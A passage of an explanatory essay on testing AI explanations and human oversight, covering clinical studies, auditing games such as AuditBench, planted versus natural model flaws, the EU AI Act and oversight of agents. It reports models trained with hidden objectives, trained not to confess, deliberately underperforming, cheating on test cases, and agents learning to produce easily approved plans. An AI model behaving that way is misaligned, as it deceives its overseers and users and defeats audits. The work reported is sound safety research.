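| Explanation C | 0 | 8 | 2 | 100 |

A and B each catch 6 errors, so a study that measured only accuracy would find no difference between them, although A leaves 25 times as much harm. The same study would rank C first.

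B leaves four mild errors and C leaves two severe ones, so B is better whenever a severe error does more than twice as much harm as a mild one. Researchers can therefore prefer B to C without agreeing on exactly how harmful each kind of error is. If an explanation also causes false alarms, the total should include the harm they do.

Observing enough severe errors is harder. Researchers need about 36 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 80% in the share that people catch. If 2 in 1,000 cases lead to a severe error, each group would need 18,000 ordinary cases. Researchers would therefore have to include far more edge cases than people meet at work, then weight the results by how often each kind of case occurs.

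### Telling people where the model fails

Some AI errors are predictable from the type of case. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tests whether it helps to tell people about these patterns. A behaviour description states how the AI performs on one type of case, for example that it is right on only 20% of such cases. Unlike a heatmap or feature weights, the description gives no reason for the model's answer.

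In the experiment, 225 Mechanical Turk participants each judged 30 cases in one of three tasks, working without AI, with AI, or with AI and behaviour descriptions. The simulated AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but on only 2 of 5 cases of one difficult type and 1 of 5 cases of another. The descriptions appeared only with the difficult cases.

| Task | Difficult types | Accuracy with AI and descriptions, compared with no AI (95% confidence interval) |
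|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Reviews under 50 words; reviews with more than three exclamation marks | 6 to 22 points higher |
| Labelling satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference |
| Identifying birds | Two species of wren; two species of woodpecker | 0 to 16 points higher |

These gains combine the effect of the AI's advice with that of the descriptions. Overall accuracy was not significantly higher with descriptions than with the AI's advice alone on any task. With about 25 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

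The clearest evidence that the descriptions helped comes from the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did significantly worse on these birds than people without AI, so the advice had misled some of them on birds they would have got right alone. People who also saw the descriptions avoided this loss.

On the hotel reviews, the descriptions did not improve accuracy on the difficult types. Cabrera and colleagues think participants did not know whether to overrule the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. But a review is either genuine or fake, so reversing the verdicts of an AI that is right 20% of the time gives 80% accuracy. Someone who followed the AI on ordinary reviews and reversed its verdicts on both difficult types would have been right on 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 of the 30 reviews. Copying the AI throughout would have given 22, and the average participant did worse. Telling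 participants that the opposite verdict is usually right for short reviews might have been more useful than giving them an accuracy figure.

The researchers also told participants in both AI groups that the AI was 90% accurate, when it was right on 73% of their cases. The descriptions may have helped partly by correcting this overestimate. A hospital that reported the AI's true accuracy might see a smaller benefit.

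Accuracy by type of case is an indirect measure of whether people have learned where a model fails, because they may know that the AI confuses two woodpecker species but be unable to tell the birds apart themselves. A more direct test would be to show people new cases without the AI's answers, ask which ones it will get wrong, and compare their predictions with its actual errors. In the glioma example, a surgeon who correctly predicts that the AI will fail mainly on blurred scans can order another scan, even if they can't grade the blurred ones themselves.

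People's opinions are not a good substitute for such a test. Those who saw descriptions did not differ significantly from those who saw none in how helpful they rated the AI, how much they trusted it or how willing they were to use it again.

### Flaws that users do not know to look for

Developers can describe only the failures they know about. An explanation would be especially valuable if it exposed unknown failures, such as a network's reliance on a shortcut that nobody suspects.

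According to Jin and colleagues, a 2022 paper by Adebayo and colleagues examined this problem with computational tests and a user study, and found that explanations generated for finished models were ineffective in helping end users detect shortcuts they did not already know about. Detecting an unknown shortcut is harder than confirming a suspected one. A surgeon who has heard that the network may rely on a label in the corner can check whether the heatmap marks that corner. If the network relies instead on a slight difference in brightness between two hospitals' scanners, the heatmap may just colour the tumour and look normal.

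A test of whether people can detect a shortcut must also count false alarms on models without it. For example, 60% of surgeons who see heatmaps might report a problem with a network that relies on the scanner's brightness. That would be encouraging if 10% reported a problem with a sound network, but not if 50% did.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, studied how advice from a biased model affects clinicians. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states each read nine short accounts of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. Two of the cases had no AI predictions, to establish each clinician's baseline, and six had them. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the predictions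 with image-based explanations and 231 saw them without.

Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 4.4% higher than at baseline when they saw the standard model's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3% when the predictions were systematically biased, even though the clinicians had professional training, could disregard the AI and in half the cases could see which part of the image had influenced it. Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not prevent the harm.

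Average accuracy could hide this harm. Suppose a model gives biased advice about one group, 10% of patients, and standard advice about everyone else. If the effects in the study applied to each group, average accuracy would rise by 0.9 × 4.4 − 0.1 × 11.3 = 2.8%. The hospital would report an improvement even though its doctors made more mistakes on patients in the first group. Researchers should therefore report results separately for each group that a biased model could affect.

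An explanation can also conceal a flaw, as in Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment with a biased bail model. According to Jin and colleagues, the participants were 47 law students, whose trust rose when an explanation hid the bias. Trust ratings are usually hard to interpret, but here the researchers knew the model was unfair, so any increase in trust was a mistake. The students' legal education evidently did not prevent it, perhaps because nothing in the explanations looked legally suspect.

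Faithfulness scores may not detect such an explanation, since Jin and colleagues note that developers can optimise explanations to appear fair and still score highly. One common score measures how often a simple rule gives the same answer as the model. If a model refuses bail by race, and race coincides with earlier jail terms for 90% of defendants, a rule that mentions only jail terms will agree with the model 90% of the time. To find the bias, an auditor has to examine the 10% of cases where the rule and the model disagree, or change a defendant's recorded race and run the model again.

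### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a flaw into a language model and another tries to find it. The researchers know the flaw, so they can judge a tool by what its users discover rather than by how convincing its output looks. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, in which the model had a hidden objective of exploiting the system that scored its answers. Three of four human teams found this objective. In another game, auditors who could only question models and read their answers failed to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed.

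Human auditors are expensive, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced them with an AI agent, a language model that carries out many steps by itself. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They instilled the behaviour using either documents that described it or sample conversations that showed it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess.

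The agent could always chat with the model under test, and it received one other tool in each condition. After investigating, it listed ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. An investigation succeeded if another language model judged that any guess described that behaviour. The agent repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Investigations that succeeded |
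|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with varied prompts from a second AI | 58.0% |
| Forcing the first words of an answer, with varied prompts from a second AI | 51.6% |
| Summaries and transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Altering internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Tools that expose a model's internal activity helped only with some models. When the researchers had instilled the behaviour with documents and used the milder training against confessing, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stricter training, they made the agent slightly less successful than chat alone.

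One reason is that agents did not always use what a tool showed them. One model cheated on programming problems by writing solutions that worked only for the test cases. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into recurring patterns, picked out features related to competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and never identified the cheating. With a model that opposed AI regulation, by contrast, similar features raised successful investigations from 1 to 8 out of 16. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between what a tool reveals and what its user achieves. The same problem occurs when a surgeon overlooks useful information in a heatmap.

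The success rate also omits information that matters for safety. The agent succeeds even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong, but a company that delayed a release to investigate all ten would waste a lot of work. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the main results do not show how often the agent would report a problem in a sound model. The success rate also counts finding a model's flattery as much as finding its secret loyalty to a foreign government. As in the earlier example of ten errors, two tools could therefore have the same success rate even if one missed every dangerous behaviour.

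### Planted flaws and natural ones

An auditing game is a realistic test only if planted flaws are about as hard to find as accidental ones. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, examined how much the difficulty of finding planted flaws depends on how researchers plant them. They trained 61 small language models to each have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and tried to adjust them so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often.

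The tools' success still varied widely between training methods. Flaws were often harder to find when the researchers had mixed them into a realistic stage of the model's original training instead of adding them afterwards. Szablewski and colleagues also trained another 96 models on the outputs of other models, and these were generally much harder to audit. All the models were small, so the size of the differences may not carry over to large ones. The study still gives good reason to doubt any tool that has only worked on flaws planted in one way.

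In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for flaws they had not planted. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, many from real conversations, and had an AI agent look for unexpected behaviour. In one case, Google's language model Gemma 3 was asked to explain a program and gave the wrong range for a random-number function. The agent suspected that the names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min", had misled the model. The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses with the original names, and in 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

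The researchers then used such experiments to test explanation tools. Another AI read the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and estimated the probability that the change would affect the behaviour. It did this either without tools or with one of three that read the model's internal activity. The researchers found the correct answer by running the changed prompt and counting responses. A change counted as having an effect if it shifted the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if it shifted it by 15 or less.

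None of the tools improved the predictions. This result held for two models under test and for predictors from three developers, and an overnight attempt to find better settings and instructions did not change it. Karvonen had led the development of one of the three tools, so he had no obvious reason to want this result.

The tools' output suggests why they failed here after succeeding in auditing games. A planted flaw often appears as something that does not belong in the conversation, such as a secret word that nobody has mentioned. When a model makes a natural mistake, the cause is already in the prompt, and the auditor needs to know which part of it led to the behaviour. One tool's descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but stated the connection between them for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect.

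Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody needs a tool to predict the outcome of an experiment they can run. They treat the result as a warning about questions that no simple experiment can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it had recognised a test without saying so. The predictors were AI systems, and people might use the tools differently. When people can reproduce a failure, however, experiments may explain it better than the tools do. A hospital that suspects its network of relying on the label in the corner can cover the label, run the network on the scan again and see whether the grade changes.

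### What European law requires of overseers

European law places part of the responsibility for safety on the person who supervises the AI. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarise in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, the people who do this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
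- stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output
- intervene in its operation, and disregard, override or reverse its output

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July and moved the start of the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

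A heatmap and an override button do not show that a surgeon has these abilities. The clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues could interpret and reject the AI's output in a formal sense, yet biased predictions made them less accurate. Developers would make a more convincing case by giving surgeons a set of scans that includes edge cases and reporting how many severe errors they catch, how many correct grades they reject, and whether they can predict where the network will fail. Mitchell and colleagues criticise governance rules for barely addressing whether overseers can realistically meet such demands at each decision.

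### When the overseer has to watch an agent

Mitchell and colleagues focus mainly on AI agents that edit files, run programs or make payments for their users. A surgeon checks one suggested grade, but someone overseeing an agent may have to follow a long series of actions while it works. They need to understand its plan, judge each request for permission and foresee what could go wrong, often while doing their own work. People who face many such requests tend to stop checking what they approve.

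Suppose an agent asks for permission 200 times a day. If a proper check takes two minutes, the overseer needs 6 hours and 40 minutes a day to check every request. At ten seconds per request, they finish in about 33 minutes but can hardly be reading the details.

The paper's central claim is that overseeing agents also damages the abilities it requires. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared they are when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that users of AI agents lose skills and awareness in the same way. They add that training agents on users' approvals may make the problem worse. A tired overseer approves plans that are confidently worded and easy to skim, so the agent learns to produce more of them, whether or not they are sound.

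They recommend that developers have people record their own view before they see the agent's proposal, or group related actions for review together. Employers can rotate staff, schedule breaks, have people regularly do the task without AI, and make sure overseers don't benefit from approving the agent's work. These measures have drawbacks, and some could backfire. As with making doctors wait for an AI's advice, slowing overseers down could lead them to block useful actions as well as harmful ones.

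Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. The second is that better explanations and records of the agent's actions will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but say an explanation helps only if the reader still has the attention and knowledge to examine it. The third is that oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want. They reply that nobody has shown this is achievable, and that training on users' preferences is a poor way to achieve it if users no longer check properly.

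The reply about explanations seems right, and fits experiments in which people accepted advice without studying the reasons for it. The evidence that oversight itself erodes people's abilities is weaker. Some of it comes from people's own accounts of their work, and some from studies of other activities, such as an experiment that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Experience doesn't always make people worse at working with AI. In the study by Cabrera and colleagues, people who saw behaviour descriptions became more accurate during the hotel review and bird tasks, although the sessions lasted only about 15 minutes.

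*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that people came to rely more over time on systems designed for immediate efficiency, especially those that gave direct answers instead of helping them deliberate. When such a system later made mistakes, people were less able to detect even obvious ones. This is more direct support for the claim that use can weaken vigilance, but it also suggests that the damage depends on how developers design the system.

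In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) studied human oversight of agents through fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They distinguish between checking an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it in real time and steering it, and warn that a small mistake can spread throughout a workflow. An explanation written at the end would therefore help people check the work but might arrive too late for monitoring or steering.

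Employers could plant known errors in the agent's work, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, to check whether overseers are becoming less vigilant. If 1 in 500 requests is harmful, an overseer who handles 1,000 a week meets about two real cases, too few to measure vigilance. With 50 planted errors a week, a fall from 45 caught in the first week to 30 in the tenth would be clear evidence of decline. The planted errors would probably also keep overseers more alert, so they might catch fewer real errors without them.

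The same method could test explanations. Half of the overseers would see the agent's reasons with each request, and the other half would see only the requested action. If the reasons help in the first week but not in the tenth, the overseers may have stopped reading them, and a short study would miss this change. Some planted errors should be ones that would cause serious damage if real, such as deleting a patient database, and researchers should report the results for these separately from those for trivial errors.
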